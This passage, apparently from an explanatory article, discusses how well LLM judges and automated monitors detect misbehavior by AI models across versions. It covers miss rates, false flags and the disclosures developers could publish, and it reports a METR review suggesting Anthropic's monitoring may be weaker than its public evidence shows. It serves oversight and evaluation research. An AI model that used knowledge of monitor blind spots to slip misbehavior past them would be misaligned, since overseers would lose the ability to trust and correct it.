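The judge is clearly more lenient toward the new version than the experts are. The judge may be missing more misbehavior, or the experts may be wrongly flagging more behavior. To choose between these explanations, an auditor has to treat one set of labels as the reference, as Dubois and colleagues do with human scores in one of their examples. If the experts and the judge both missed more of the new version's misbehavior, and by the same amount, the last term would be close to zero and the model would show an improvement.

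The model also combines missed misbehavior and false flags, so a judge that makes more of both errors could have the same flag rate as before. With enough reference labels, analysts can avoid this by fitting the model separately to actual misbehavior and to acceptable outputs. For rare misbehavior, they would again need many confirmed cases.

### What developers should publish

Li recommends publishing the judge's false-flag and miss rates for each version next to the scores. Crayton also asks for the raw counts behind them, the sampling plan and the agreement between raters. For a reader to judge a misbehavior trend, a report should include:

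- the rubric, and both versions' rates under it if it has changed
- how the developer chose the tasks, and whether both versions had the same ones
- who or what labeled the outputs, when, and whether they could tell which version was which
- the number of outputs, flags and missing or unreadable verdicts for each version
- how many flagged and passed outputs from each version experts checked, how they chose them, and how many were misbehavior
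- who provided the reference labels, and how often they disagreed
- the corrected change with its interval, and how far sensitivity would have to fall to erase it

The counts of checked outputs matter most, because readers can use them to calculate each version's error rates. The OpenAI comparisons discussed earlier lack these counts.

Outside reviews don't necessarily fill this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company evaluates its automated monitoring and argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation organization METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's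 methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Those doubts concern sensitivity, which METR had no way to measure. The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers couldn't sample and label outputs themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced greater access for outside evaluators. If that includes raw transcripts, evaluators could check a random sample of the transcripts the monitors passed, from both the old and new versions.
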